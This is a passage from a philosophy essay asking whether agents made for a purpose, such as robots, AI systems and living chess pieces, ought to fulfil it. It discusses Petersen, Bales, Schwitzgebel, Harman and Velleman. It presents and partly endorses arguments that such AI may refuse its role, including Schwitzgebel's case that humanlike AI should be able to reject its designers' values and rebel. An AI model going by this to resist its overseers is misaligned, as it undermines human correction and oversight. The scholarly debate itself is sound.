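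AI developers have to decide which of these grounds to appeal to when they write down how their systems should behave. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, relies heavily on reasons. The company explains most of its requests and hopes that Claude will come to agree with them. It also compares Claude to an employee, who follows reasonable instructions but refuses to do something seriously wrong, though it admits that the comparison is imperfect because Claude isn't paid and can't quit as a person can. Anthropic claims the final say on safety because current laws and norms make it responsible for Claude, not because it has any special wisdom. It doesn't want Claude's safe behaviour to depend on Claude finding its reasons convincing. OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 versions, relies more on authority. It sets out a chain of command in which OpenAI's own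 rules come first, then instructions from developers who build on its models, then instructions from users. OpenAI explains many of the rules, but mostly to help a model interpret them, and the model isn't supposed to pursue further goals of its own. Neither company argues that a system ought to do its job simply because somebody made it for that job.

### Wanting to do it

It might seem that a made agent needs no further reason if it already wants to do what its maker had in mind. Petersen's favourite example from life is the Labrador retriever. People bred Labradors to fetch, but anyone who has thrown a stick for one can see that the dog itself wants to fetch it. He imagines a robot that enjoys the look and smell of clean laundry as much as people enjoy a good meal, and he defends making one with a thought experiment about a machine called the Person-o-Matic, which produces any sort of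 person at the push of a button. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. It is permissible to make a person much like us, whether out of flesh or metal.
2. It is also permissible to give her an unusually strong love of art or science, or of helping people. Natural selection might one day produce people like that, and an exact copy of one would be as free as the original.
3. A person who loves laundry differs only in what she loves, and there is nothing wrong with loving laundry.
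4. Letting someone pursue her own harmless ends isn't using her merely as a means, even if it happens to suit us.
5. So it is permissible to make a person who loves laundry and let her do ours.

Even if every step of the argument is right, its conclusion is about what makers may do, and it doesn't follow that the robot has a duty to do laundry. The robot has a reason to do laundry in the way that a keen gardener has a reason to garden. If it would rather watch the birds one morning, it isn't wronging anybody, unless it has promised someone a clean shirt. The same goes for chess pieces made to enjoy being sacrificed.

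Petersen accepts this. He thinks that being a person includes being able to reflect on your desires and reject them. A laundry robot would find this very hard, because its love of laundry might be as strong as our desire for food or sex, but Gandhi fasted and priests give up sex. If the robot decided on reflection to give up laundry, Petersen says, forcing it to continue would be slavery. He also thinks that if people no longer had any laundry to do, we would have to dirty some clothes just to give the robot something to wash. So even on his view, the makers have a duty to the robot because of what they made it want.

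Petersen comes closest to function-relative morality when he considers what an Aristotelian should say about designed servants. Human beings may have a natural way of living well, but robots have no nature apart from their design, so a laundry robot would flourish by doing laundry. This is plausible for the robot Petersen describes, because its designers also made it love laundry. If it hated laundry instead, laundry would still be its purpose, but nobody would say that it was flourishing.

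### Desires that somebody else chose

Mark Walker objected to designed servants in 2006, using the example of the Mary Poppins 3000, a robot nanny whose highest goal is to look after your particular children and who begs at your front door for the chance. According to Petersen, Walker calls her a "happy slave". He argues that an autonomous person chooses and carries out a plan for her own life, and that the nanny's makers took this away from her by choosing the plan themselves.

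Petersen replies that everybody starts out with desires they didn't choose. If a sculptor with a strong inborn love of sculpture is free, a nanny with an equally strong inborn love of children is free too. He suspects that people who deny this are confusing her with someone who had other plans until a company brainwashed her. This seems a good answer to the claim that having unchosen desires is enough to make someone lack autonomy.

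Bales doesn't make that claim. He doubts that his own autonomy would suffer if he found out that a god had designed him. His objection is to making *willing servants*, which exist in order to satisfy our desires and want nothing else. He imagines them in the best possible circumstances. They are happy, nobody asks them to do anything immoral, and they could leave whenever they liked, though they never will. His argument has five main steps:

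1. Whether someone is autonomous depends partly on how she stands to other people and how she came by her desires.
2. A willing servant's desires all derive from someone else's. It wants to vacuum because somebody wants a clean floor.
3. An agent like that isn't governing itself, and it lacks self-respect.
4. People who design an agent to be like that show no respect for its agency, so their influence on its desires is illegitimate.
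5. So willing servitude impairs the servant's autonomy, and there is a strong reason, though not a conclusive one, against creating willing servants.

Bales supports the first step with Alfred Mele's story of two graduate students. Ann is naturally hard-working. Beth wasn't, until the dean hypnotised her to make her psychologically just like Ann. They now have the same desires, but only Ann seems autonomous. For the third step, he uses Thomas Hill's example of a wife who lives entirely for her husband, buying the clothes he prefers and inviting the guests he wants to see.

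The best reply to the Beth example is that the dean removed other interests she used to have, whereas the servant never had other interests. Bales therefore needs the fourth step to explain what is wrong with a servant's desires when there were no earlier ones to replace. The second step also has a gap, because Petersen's robot doesn't do laundry in order to please people. It likes clean shirts, and would presumably like them even if no one else were around. Bales accepts that his argument about derived desires applies only to a servant that wants to serve, so against the laundry robot he has to rely on the makers' reasons for designing it as they did.

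Bales asks whether we should create servants, not what they should do once they exist. But if he is right, the makers can't cite a servant's enthusiasm as evidence that it consented, just as a salesman who hypnotised you into wanting a boat couldn't defend the sale by saying you were happy to sign. The servant can still have a reason to do what it wants. Beth really does love the library now, and she might decide on reflection to stay there. Her love of the library gives her a reason to write her thesis, but it doesn't give her a duty to the dean to write it.

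Bales and Petersen also agree that a servant's job has moral limits. Bales stipulates that his servants never have to do anything wrong, and Petersen says it would be wrong to design a person with a strong desire to kill. Neither derives these limits from the servant's purpose.

### What Klara owes herself

Schwitzgebel does have a view about what a happy servant ought to do, and his example is Klara, the narrator of Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*. She is an "Artificial Friend" who exists to look after a girl called Josie and would gladly die to make Josie's life a little better. At the end of the book she is in a junkyard, remembering her years of service with satisfaction.

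A function-relativist should think Klara has done everything she ought to do, since nobody could be a better Artificial Friend. Schwitzgebel admits there is something beautiful about how well she fulfils her role. But he thinks she fails in her duties to herself, because she doesn't see that she matters as much as Josie does. He blames her manufacturers for this, not Klara.

He calls an AI system *safe* if we can rely on it not to act against human interests, and *aligned* if its goals match human goals. He then argues:

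1. Safe and aligned AI systems can't reject their designers' values and rebel against oppression.
2. Any AI with humanlike moral standing should be able to do both.
3. So no AI with humanlike moral standing should be safe and aligned.

Schwitzgebel offers a second version because someone might say that Klara could rebel but never would. On this version, such an AI should also tend to question its designers' values and be inclined to rebel if people oppress it.

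The first premise depends on Schwitzgebel's strong definitions. By his standards, an AI that insists on its turn with a library book isn't perfectly safe, because somebody else wants the book. Most people who want safe AI wouldn't object to that. They are worried about violence, and an AI could refuse a degrading order, complain about it and walk out without hurting anyone. Schwitzgebel thinks that isn't always enough, since people who are badly enough oppressed may fight back, and perhaps ought to. But his argument is much stronger against an AI that would put up with anything than against one that would refuse and stay peaceful.

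The second premise rests on the importance of self-respect. One of Schwitzgebel's arguments for it starts from the fact that we ought to recognise the worth of other people. He asks us to imagine seeing a train full of passengers in a mirror and then realising that we are one of them. It would be strange to decide then that this passenger alone deserved no respect. He concedes that the second premise won't persuade a classical utilitarian, who may see nothing wrong with a world full of delighted servants.

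A better objection is that Klara doesn't rank her own interests below Josie's, because helping Josie *is* her main interest. Schwitzgebel's remarks about soldiers suggest an answer. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save a child's life is probably admirable, but it would be a mistake for him to die to save the child's left hand, or to spare a friend a 5% risk of death. Klara would die for even a modest improvement in Josie's life. If she would sacrifice another Artificial Friend for that, we would say she was undervaluing that Friend, so she is presumably undervaluing herself. This argument is convincing about her willingness to die, but less convincing about the time she spends keeping Josie company, which a person with plenty of self-respect might also enjoy.

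It is also hard to see how Klara could have a *duty* to herself to want more than this. If I owe you ten pounds, you can let me off, so if Klara owes something to herself, she should be able to let herself off. It is safer to say that she may refuse to sacrifice herself than that she must. This weaker claim still counts against function-relative morality, because she may refuse on the same grounds as anyone else, even if she is an excellent Artificial Friend.

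Schwitzgebel's more extreme example is a cow in one of Douglas Adams's novels that has human intelligence and wants people to eat it. It recommends parts of its body to some diners, takes an order for four rare steaks and goes off to shoot itself. If it changed its mind on the way to the kitchen, it wouldn't be doing anything wrong, even though it was made to be eaten, had wanted this all its life and had left the diners expecting steak.

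### Not building such agents

Bryson (2016), in *Patiency Is Not a Virtue*, argues that we should avoid these questions by not making machines that raise them. People decide what sort of machines to build as well as what moral status to give them, so they needn't build machines that compete with us, long for higher status or fear injury. She thinks AI works best as an extension of our own needs and desires, a kind of mental prosthesis. She meant the title of her earlier article, *Robots Should Be Slaves*, to say that robots should be servants we own and shouldn't be people, although it sounds like a defence of owning people.

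Bryson allows that a machine could do something moral. On her definition, it would need more than one possible action, one of which society regards as more socially beneficial than the others, and it would need to be able to recognise and choose that action. But she doesn't think this makes the machine responsible. If your dog or your car kills a child, a court may find you guilty of negligence, and she sees no reason to treat robots differently. She thinks that if we blame a robot for doing what we designed it to do, we disown our responsibility for the design, so the people who gave a machine its job must answer for the harm it does.

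She assumes that we control what we make, and says that our control over when and how we create a robot is perfect. That is too optimistic, because the cleaning robot that learned to head for the windows had a goal nobody meant to give it. Bales adds that we don't firmly understand what gives something moral status, so people could build a machine that has it without realising.

This uncertainty affects one of Bryson's proposals. She thinks we can design machines without the unhappiness that evolved social animals may feel when others dominate them. That does no harm if the machine isn't a person, but if it is, we have made another Klara. Schwitzgebel therefore advises against designing AI systems to be safe and aligned unless we know that they lack humanlike moral standing. This is close to Bryson's own position for anyone who isn't sure what they are building. It is good advice for the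 carver before the knight is made, but it doesn't help a knight that is already alive decide whether to move.

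## Step four: standards that vary with nature, goals and environment

Even if the knight's function gave it a reason to move, that reason would settle what the knight ought to do only if it were a moral reason and no standard common to all agents overruled it.

We can write the idea that duties vary from one agent to another as a formula:

ought(agent) = f(nature, goals, environment)

Here f is a function in the mathematical sense, a rule that takes in facts about an agent and determines what it ought to do. An agent's nature is what kind of thing it is and what it can do, and its environment includes other agents as well as its physical surroundings. A function-relativist has a stronger case if she starts with the agent's own goals than if she replaces them in the formula with its maker's purpose, because a maker's purpose seems to give the agent little reason to do anything.

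### One rule, different duties

Suppose someone is drowning off a beach, and a weak swimmer and a buoyant robot are both on shore. The rule is that you must go in if the expected number of lives saved is greater than the expected number lost, and otherwise you may stay ashore. For this example, losing the robot counts as losing a life.

| Agent | Expected lives saved | Expected lives lost | Difference | Verdict |
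|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human swimmer | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.2 | May stay ashore |
| Buoyant robot | 0.9 | 0.01 | +0.89 | Must go in |

The swimmer and the robot have different duties under the same rule, which doesn't mention humans or robots. If somebody hands the swimmer a life jacket that changes her figures to 0.5 and 0.1, she must go in too. If a storm changes the robot's figures to 0.1 and 0.3, it may stay on the sand. Nature and environment matter here, but goals don't, since a robot that hates getting wet still has to go. A utilitarian could accept all of this without being any kind of relativist.

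A relativist thinks that f can change from one agent to another. She might hold that the swimmer must follow the rescue rule, while the robot, which cleans the lighthouse lamp, must follow the rule "Never leave your post". The robot's 0.9 chance of saving a life then makes no difference to what it ought to do. She adds that no further standard shows either rule to be the correct one.

We can't use the formula to decide which of these views is right, because we can always combine several rules into one. "If you are human, follow the rescue rule, and if you are a lighthouse robot, never leave your post" is a single rule, and it gives every verdict the relativist wants. So we have to ask whether anything explains why each agent has the duties it has, rather than count rules. In the rescue case, concern for people's lives explains both verdicts. The combined rule has no such explanation, and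 a relativist has to hold that it doesn't need one.

Velleman says a relativist has to claim that the same facts are a complete reason to build a lean-to in one community and a hut in another. It wouldn't be relativism to claim that needing shelter *and being an Mbuti* is a reason to build a lean-to, while needing shelter *and being a Kikuyu* (a member of a people in Kenya) is a reason to build a hut, because everyone could accept both claims. The relativist can't explain the difference by a universal duty to follow local customs, because she denies that there are universal duties. For the same reason, a function-relativist can't appeal to "Do what you are for" as a universal duty.

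Relativists also disagree about whose standard counts. *Agent relativism* applies the standard of whoever is acting, while *appraiser relativism* applies the standard of whoever is judging. Under appraiser relativism, a chess fanatic could truly say that the knight ought to move and a pacifist could truly say that it ought not. Function-relativists need agent relativism, because they think the knight ought to move no matter who is judging. Neither view follows from people's differing moral opinions, since some of those opinions could be mistaken.

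### Bees and indestructible robots

A well-known argument that duties depend on nature comes from Darwin's *The Descent of Man* (1871). He thought that if people grew up under exactly the same conditions as hive-bees, unmarried women would believe they had a sacred duty to kill their brothers, as worker bees kill drones, and mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters. He expected any social animal with enough intelligence to develop a conscience, but not necessarily one like ours.

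This is a claim about what such creatures would believe, and they could be wrong. Whether they would be wrong seems to depend on the circumstances. If the drones are eating honey that the hive needs to get through the winter, killing them may be the only way for any of the bees to survive, and people in an overcrowded lifeboat have faced similar choices. If the hive is in a heated greenhouse with unlimited sugar water, it is much harder to believe that the workers ought to kill their brothers. If they still ought to, merely because they are bees, then their nature affects what they ought to do independently of their circumstances.

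Darwin ended the same chapter by saying that social instincts, together with intelligence and habit, naturally lead to the golden rule. A bee who followed this rule would have to ask whether she would want her sisters to kill her if she were a drone. She might answer yes, because bees might care more about the hive than about themselves. The rule would then permit her to kill drones, though it forbids us to do the same to each other. It would still be the same rule, and it would forbid the killing if bees cared about their own lives as we do.

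In *The Objectivist Ethics* (1961), Ayn Rand, the novelist who founded Objectivism, imagined an immortal robot that nothing can damage or change. She thought it couldn't have values, because it would have nothing to gain or lose. Living things have to act to stay alive, so things can be good or bad for them. Rand concluded that a creature's own life is its ultimate value, and that what it ought to do depends on what its kind needs to live.

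Robert Nozick objected in *On the Randian Argument* (1971) that even if only living things can have values, it doesn't follow that life is itself a value. That seems right, since only people in debt can enjoy paying off a debt, but this is no reason to get into debt.

Using Rand's robot to support step four has another problem. If the robot were on the beach, it would have nothing to lose by going into the water, so by the rescue rule it would have a stronger duty to go than anyone else there. Rand's argument shows at most that the robot wouldn't gain anything by going, but the person in the water has a great deal to gain. An agent's nature may settle what is good for it, and so what others owe it, but what it owes others also depends on their natures.

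Blackford (2021), in *Destiny and Desire*, discusses a more moderate view that the philosopher Nicholas Agar calls *species relativism*. Agar thinks members of one species can properly value experiences and ways of living that have no value for members of another, though he doesn't think moral truth varies between cultures. His view is plausible as a claim about what makes a life go well, since a squid's life is no worse for never hearing an opera.

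The view would be less plausible as a claim about duties. Agar counts someone as human if she belongs to the population of *Homo sapiens*, whose members can breed with one another and not with outsiders. If duties depended on species in this sense, a group of people could acquire new duties when its members lost the ability to have children with the rest of us. That seems irrelevant to whether they may rob us. Blackford also doubts that humans share the single set of values the view relies on. Nearly everyone cares about their children and about security, but some clashes of values look permanent even within a single society.

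Allen Buchanan, another philosopher Blackford discusses, points out that people can judge human nature to be partly good and partly bad, so they seem to have a standard somewhat independent of their idea of human nature. Blackford suggests that it may be part of our nature to develop such standards. Even if so, someone who uses one to condemn the human taste for revenge isn't treating whatever is natural to her species as right. A thoughtful bee could condemn the killing of drones in the same way.

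### Aliens, Caligula and the pebble-sorters

Goals may seem more promising than nature, because it is hard to see how someone could have a reason to do something that serves nothing she cares about. In *Moral Relativism Defended* (1975), Harman used this thought to explain *inner judgements*, his term for judgements that someone ought to do something, or that it was wrong of him to do something. He thought these judgements imply that the agent has reasons to act and that the speaker endorses those reasons. Calling someone evil, or an enemy, doesn't imply this.

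He imagined beings from outer space who don't care at all about human life. We could call them dangerous and fight them, but he thought it would be odd to say they ought not to hurt us. He said the same about a contented employee of Murder, Incorporated, who grew up respecting his fellow gangsters and despising everyone else.

Harman wrote this kind of "ought" as a relation between four things, Ought(A, D, C, M), where A is an agent, D a type of act, C the considerations in favour of the act, and M the attitudes that make those considerations matter to the agent. Suppose I cook dinner and tell you that you ought to wash up. You are A, washing up is D, my having cooked is C, and our shared intention to divide the housework fairly is M. If you had neither that intention nor any other attitude that made my cooking matter to you, I couldn't truly say that you ought, in this sense, to wash up.

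Many people would say that the gangster ought not to kill anyone. Harman could point out that it sounds feeble to say that Hitler ought not to have ordered the murder of the Jews, but that may only be because it is an understatement. It would also sound feeble to call the murders harmful, even though they certainly were.

Even if Harman is right about how we use "ought", his view doesn't establish function-relativism. He claims that people who don't share the gangster's attitudes can't properly tell him that he ought not to kill, but he doesn't claim that the gangster ought to kill. A function-relativist claims that the knight morally ought to move. On Harman's account, this would require the knight to have some attitude that gives weight to the player's plans, and a knight that only wants to live may not have one.

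Sharon Street goes further in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), where she discusses an ideally coherent version of the Roman emperor Caligula, an example from Allan Gibbard. His sole aim is to make other people suffer as much as possible. He isn't mistaken about any facts, and none of his other attitudes conflicts with his cruelty. Street thinks that an agent's reasons depend on what follows from its own values, so she accepts that this Caligula has most reason to torture people. She argues that this seems absurd partly because we picture a real man, who would have cared about other things too. A creature with no other concerns would be much more alien to us than any human tyrant. She is right that we should be less confident about the reasons of a creature we can barely imagine, but that should also make us less confident in her conclusion that it has most reason to torture.

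The creatures in Yudkowsky's (2008) fable *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* are more peaceful, at least towards outsiders. They think the point of life is to build correct heaps, but they can't say what makes a heap correct. Long ago a great leader built a heap of 91, and his followers admired it for centuries before everyone agreed that it was wrong. Two countries later fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1,957, which ended when a philosopher set a heap of 103 beside a heap of 19. Readers of the fable noticed that the creatures want heaps whose size is a prime number, one divisible only by itself and 1. Neither 91 (7 × 13) nor 1,957 (19 × 103) is prime.

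Some of Yudkowsky's pebble-sorters are Heap Relativists, who think that opinions about heaps are only fashions. They are mistaken, because 91 isn't prime whatever anyone thinks of it. But the pebble-sorters' standard has no authority over anyone else. A human visitor could tell them which heaps are correct without having any reason to build one. Yudkowsky was writing about artificial intelligence. His pebble-sorters assume that any sufficiently intelligent machine would see that a heap of 8 is wrong, but it might see that 8 isn't prime and build the heap anyway.

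The pebble-sorter example is probably the best illustration of what function-relativists mean, because the standard is objective but limited to one kind of agent. But it is doubtful that the standard is moral. A pebble-sorter who builds a heap of 8 hasn't hurt anybody, and the pebble-sorters' concern with heaps seems closer to a passion for chess than to a view about how to treat people.

### Fitness for a niche

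Hall (2000), in *Ethics for Machines*, makes morality depend on a society's surroundings. He compares moral codes to languages, since people are born ready to learn one and the codes they can learn vary within limits. Codes also evolve. A code gets people to act against their own interests and common sense, and it tends to spread if this makes their society more numerous, enviable, militarily powerful or able to pass on its ideas. Hall thinks a code has "only fitness for a particular niche", and that evolution no more produces one perfect code than one perfect animal. For example, a strict duty to give strangers water may suit a desert people best but be unnecessary for people who live beside a river.

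Hall adds that his theory isn't purely relativistic, because some codes are better than others. He takes the general good to be a society's fitness or dynamism. In the formula, his theory has one rule f, which takes the environment as one of its inputs. He can therefore say that codes suit niches and still want robots to have a "universal ethics" that would be as valuable to them as to us. But because he judges every society by the same test, his theory doesn't support the last part of step four.

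The test itself is hard to accept. Hall mentions slavery as a common historical practice when discussing viable codes that assign people different moral ranks. He isn't recommending it, but if a slaveholding empire outgrew and conquered its neighbours, he would have trouble explaining what was wrong with its code. Voss, in *Critique of Josh Hall's 'Ethics for Machines'*, complains that Hall confuses description with prescription and never clearly defines or justifies the goal of "group dynamism". This seems fair. Hall may be right about how codes spread, but a person the empire enslaved could accept his description and still have no reason to obey its code.

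Hall's best defence is that a code is often a better guide than the judgment of the people who follow it, because codes have adapted to long-term effects that nobody understood and people usually revise their own codes to suit themselves. That is a good reason to hesitate before dropping an old rule, especially an inconvenient one. But this reason matters only if the long-term effects are good for somebody, and we can ask who benefits from a code without asking how dynamic it makes a society.

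*Origin and alignment of goals, meaning, and morality*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, ties morality even more closely to an agent's surroundings. It treats an agent as part of a larger system, as an organ is part of a body. The system is healthy when the agent's goals are in harmony with it, and the author thinks this harmony is what people often call morality. This fits some cases well. A team usually does better when its members want it to succeed, and we often blame people who undermine a group they belong to.

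But some systems are vicious. Suppose an enslaved woman on a sugar plantation puts sand in the mill's machinery. Her goals clash with the plantation's, and the overseer's don't. If morality is alignment with the system you belong to, she is acting immorally and he isn't.

A defender could reply that the plantation belongs to a larger system, humanity, and is itself out of harmony with it. But the plantation also belongs to an empire that profits from sugar, so the defender has to explain why she ought to be in harmony with humanity rather than with the empire. The reason can't just be that humanity is larger. If the reason is that humanity includes the people who cut the cane, then the explanation depends on how the system treats those people and no longer on harmony with a system.

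The author does distinguish a healthy system from a dictatorship. A brain feels pain when the body is hurt, whereas a dictator can ignore his people's suffering or flee abroad. The distinction is sensible, but it relies on a standard for judging systems that doesn't come from being aligned with them. The author also believes that everything ultimately serves one underlying tendency of the universe. If so, the woman and the overseer both serve it already, and we can't use it to decide which of them is in the wrong.

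### Whether agents with different standards disagree

Suppose the chess player says the knight ought to move, and her nephew, who has grown fond of it, says it ought to stay where it is. If she means the standard for knights and he means the standard for human beings, they could both be right and there is nothing for them to argue about, even though they seem to contradict each other.

Velleman accepts a consequence like this for human communities. He thinks that when two people disagree about one claim, at least one of them must be wrong, so he denies that people with different moralities disagree about one claim. He compares them to two pedestrians walking in opposite directions, one told that Washington Square is "straight ahead" and the other that it is "straight back". The directions sound opposed but state different facts. Communities can still conflict in practice. In his example,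 the Kikuyu permit female circumcision and the Mbuti forbid it, so they want to treat young women differently even though there is no single claim that one accepts and the other denies.

The comparison also helps with the worry that calling an act wrong-for-a-knight only reports a fact about knights. If Velleman asks the way to the square, he can use the answer "straight ahead". He couldn't use the answer "straight ahead of David Velleman at noon on New Year's Day 2020" unless he also knew that he was David Velleman and that it was noon on that day. Similarly, an anthropologist who says "wrong for the Mbuti" is reporting a fact about them, but an Mbuti who says "wrong", leaving "for us" unspoken, is guiding her own conduct.

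Velleman thinks that reasons depend on a point of view, and that a fact has weight as a reason only where people feel drawn to living with others. To live together, people have to make sense of one another quickly, so they come to share ordinary ways of feeling and acting. In Greenwich Village, he says, being a widely cited scholar is a reason for people to admire you, because people there admire that sort of person.

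This explains well how a local standard could guide people, but it explains less well why people applying different standards seem to disagree. Once two pedestrians realise they are facing opposite ways, neither thinks the other has the wrong directions. But when the nephew realises that his aunt is applying the standard for chess pieces, he still thinks she is wrong about what the knight ought to do.

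Another explanation, from Velleman, is that communities divide up actions differently. He discusses *étok-étok*, a Javanese practice of polite pretence. He thinks outsiders who weigh it against the alternatives actually open to people in Java are disagreeing as one Javanese with another. That may be true of customs that outsiders barely understand, but the player, the nephew and the knight all understand exactly what the options are, including death.

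### What victims can claim

Suppose the pebble-sorters run short of stone and start to demolish a cottage with a family asleep inside. The family wake up and shout that there are people in the house. They would shout the same thing at a human demolition crew, and they can have a complaint without knowing what their attackers are or care about. Victims seem to have claims on anyone who can understand them, which is a problem for agent relativism because it bases an agent's duties on facts about the agent.

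Harman would allow the family to call the pebble-sorters enemies and fight them off. But people also fight floods without thinking the floods wrong them.

Velleman has a subtler reply, which he credits to Street. A norm can be *ubiquitous*, holding separately within every point of view, without being *universal*, which would mean holding independently of any point of view. People who call the incest taboo a human universal usually mean only that it is ubiquitous, since they don't think a community without it would be breaking some further law. If a norm against killing were ubiquitous, every victim would have protection and relativism could still be true.

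Velleman doesn't think any moral norm has to be ubiquitous, but he expects human moralities to resemble one another because people everywhere dislike pain and separation and have to coordinate. He borrows Hume's example of two people rowing a boat with an oar each. If one slacks, the boat goes round in circles, so they settle on an effort that gets them where they are going without exhausting either. He thinks the need to coordinate favours arrangements that benefit everyone involved, and that all ways of life will therefore be recognisably moral, though some will be appalling.

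This may well explain why human moralities have so much in common, but it protects people mainly because others need their cooperation. The first rower needs the second to row, whereas the pebble-sorters need nothing from the family in the cottage except their walls. New kinds of agent make the problem worse, because a norm that has merely been ubiquitous so far applies to a new robot only if the robot's own standard happens to include it, whereas a universal norm would apply regardless.

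Street can ask what it would mean for the coherent Caligula to have a reason not to torture people if he could reflect forever without finding one. A critic might answer that people can be blind to reasons, as Foot thought the calculating man was, but the pebble-sorters show that this isn't enough. We can see that 13 is a correct heap, yet that gives us no reason to build one. So the critic has to explain why another person's pain is different. She can say that pain is bad for whoever is in it, while nobody suffers when a heap has 8 pebbles. Street will say that this is a reason only for agents who care about it. Neither seems able to refute the other from premises they share.

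Even if Street is right about reasons, function-relativists would need a further argument. If Caligula has no reason to stop torturing people, it doesn't follow that torture is *morally* right for him. Someone could accept Street's account of reasons and still hold that one moral standard condemns every torturer, including Caligula, even though he has no reason to follow it.

### Criticising goals

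If an agent's goals settle what it ought to do, it is hard to see how anyone could say that the agent ought to have different goals. A miser who starves himself to save money would be doing what he ought to do.

Street can answer that few agents have only one goal. The miser probably also wants to see his grandchildren grow up, and he won't if he starves, so his other values count against his hoarding. On her view, the coherent Caligula escapes this criticism only because we stipulated that nothing else he values conflicts with his cruelty.

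Velleman makes a similar point about communities. He says the Kikuyu may have reasons of their own to give up female circumcision, because it may violate other Kikuyu customs. He also imagines a community that admires people for being rich. A dissenter there can ask what its members want from a role model and argue that wealth doesn't provide it. But Velleman thinks her attempt to justify herself will fail if her reasons never lead back to attitudes that people around her ordinarily have.

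He even allows for progress. He considers some ways of life more advanced than others because they make it easier for people to understand one another, which every community needs. He doesn't regard this as a moral ranking, and it wouldn't work well as one, because people in a strict caste society might understand exactly what everyone else was doing and why.

A function-relativist can use an agent's function to criticise its goals. If a guard dog's function is to keep strangers out, her wish to have her ears scratched is a fault. But this does not avoid the problem unless some other standard applies to the function itself, which is otherwise beyond criticism.

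These replies show that a relativist can criticise a great deal, but how much depends on what else an agent or a community happens to value. Abolitionists often argued from the Bible. Many slaveholders also claimed to follow it, so they found the abolitionists' premises hard to reject. If the slaveholders had held a more consistent creed, with no room for mercy or equality before God, they would have been harder to persuade, but it is difficult to believe that the abolitionists would then have been wrong.

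## The chess pieces that refuse to play

The living chess set combines all four steps of the argument, and a specific position makes it easier to discuss. White has a queen on c4, a knight on h6, and a king somewhere safe. Black has a king on h8, a rook on d8, and pawns on g7 and h7. An aunt is playing White against her nephew, and it is her move.

She can win in two moves (1.Qg8+ Rxg8 2.Nf7 mate). The queen goes to g8, beside the black king, and gives check. The king can't take the queen because the knight guards that square, so the rook has to. The king's own rook and pawns now leave it no escape, and the knight moves to f7 to give checkmate.

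The queen has seen all this too. Capture means death for a living piece, so when the aunt reaches for her, she holds on to her square and refuses to go.

Games like this are common in fiction, and according to TV Tropes, villains are especially fond of playing chess with people as pieces. That may be one reason readers tend to side with the piece.

### Defective or right?

A relativist who judges the queen by her purpose will call her defective. The carver made the set so that people could play chess with it, and a queen who won't leave c4 is no help to the aunt, who is playing to win. A relativist who judges the queen by her own goals will say that she is right to stay, because she wants to live.

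The aunt's purpose is less clear than it looks, though, because she also has a slower win. She can move the knight to f7, take the rook on d8, and bring the knight back through f7 to h6, giving check at every move. On move five the queen goes to g8, and it is mate because Black no longer has a rook to take her with. If the king runs to f8 earlier, the queen mates him on f7 instead. So the queen could offer to go to g8 later. A queen who makes that offer is defective if the aunt wants the pretty finish, but not if the aunt only wants to win.

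The slower win isn't kinder, because the black rook dies in it but survives the quick one. If the whole set is alive, that may matter to him.

If the aunt has only ten seconds left on her clock, enough for two moves but not for five, the slower win is ruled out and she needs the sacrifice. The two relativists then disagree only about what the queen ought to do. They could find the carver's order book, which records that he meant his queens to be sacrificed, and the queen's diary, in which she writes that she dreads it. Both relativists would accept both documents, but nothing in the story determines which one settles what the queen ought to do.

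Most people who hear the story probably side with the queen, but this doesn't show that her own goals are the right standard. Anyone who thinks that nobody has to die for another person's amusement will side with her too, and that standard could apply to everyone. To separate the two standards, we can change what the queen wants. Suppose she has no fear of capture but loves watching the black king suffer, and she refuses to move because mate would end his misery. She is still right by her own goals, but few people would take her side.

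### What FIDE asks of a piece

The queen doesn't break the rules of chess by refusing to play, because those rules bind and penalise only the players. FIDE (2022), the international chess federation, describes chess in its Laws as a game between two opponents who move their pieces, and gives each player the objective of checkmating the other. A player must make each move with one hand. If she touches a piece intending to move it, she must move it if she can. If she completes a second illegal move, she normally loses the game. The Laws do say that the bishop "may move" along a diagonal, but this means that a player may move it there.

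Suppose the aunt has already touched the queen. FIDE's rules would normally require her to move it, to any legal square she likes. If none of the pieces she has touched can move, she may make any legal move. FIDE presumably wrote this exception for pieces that have no legal move, not for pieces that refuse to move, but in its preface it asks arbiters to settle unforeseen cases by studying similar ones. So an arbiter could reasonably tell the aunt to move something else. If the queen moved to a5 on its own, he would put it back on c4, but he couldn't penalise it because he can only penalise players.

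FIDE doesn't require anyone to play good moves either. The aunt could take pity on the queen, move her king around until her time ran out, and lose without breaking a rule. Reiland's *Constitutive Rules* quotes the philosopher Bernard Suits, who distinguished the rules that make up a game from *rules of skill*, which people break by playing badly. "Give up your queen if it forces mate" is a rule of skill, so at worst the queen is stopping the aunt from playing well.

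### Rules that make a game possible

A function-relativist may feel that this overlooks how the rules of chess make the game possible. In *Speech Acts* (1969), John Searle distinguished *regulative rules*, which govern things people could do anyway, from *constitutive rules*, which make a new activity possible. A rule about waiting for the host is regulative, because people can eat together without any etiquette. The rules of chess are constitutive, because without them people could move the pieces but nobody could checkmate anybody. Philosophers have used games as a model for many other things, including normative ethics, for which *The Philosophy of Play and Games* cites a 1955 work by John Rawls.

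Searle's distinction suggests an argument for the aunt. If the rules of chess make the queen a queen, perhaps going where the player sends her is part of being a queen.

A thing can move in line with the rules of chess without playing chess. Searle wrote that playing chess consists in acting in accordance with enough of its rules. Reiland objects that someone who doesn't know how to play may make a legal move, such as pushing a pawn one square forward, and still not be playing. A person who moves pieces on a large board to show a game being played elsewhere isn't playing either, even though she knows the rules and gets every move right. On Reiland's account, players also have to put the rules in force for themselves or accept them as in force.

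The aunt and her nephew agreed to the rules when they sat down to play, but the queen didn't. If she lets the aunt move her, she takes part in the game only as a ball takes part in tennis, and a living ball that dodged the racket wouldn't be cheating.

The rules of chess don't even determine what the pieces are for. In a footnote, Reiland imagines a rite with the same rules, which people perform to discover the will of the gods. The queen would move the same way but serve a different purpose. If it refused to move, the priests might take that as a sign from the gods.

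### The queen and the coin

Wittgenstein thought the rules of chess define the pieces as well as the game. He said in 1929 that "a pawn is the sum of rules for its moves", and that you can't tell which pieces are pawns by looking at the wood. Gustafsson works out what this implies in *Wittgenstein on using language and playing chess*. You can use a hat as a bishop and an old shoe as a king. The hat is a bishop because of its history in the game, which begins on a bishop's square. If you use an eggshell as the white king and it breaks, you can put a silver dollar in its place, and the white king is still where it was. Two players who both play blindfold need no physical pieces.

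So the aunt can solve her problem with a coin. She lifts the living figure off c4, puts a coin there, and slides it to g8. The rook takes the coin, which is now the white queen, and the knight gives mate while the figure who used to be the queen watches from beside the clock.

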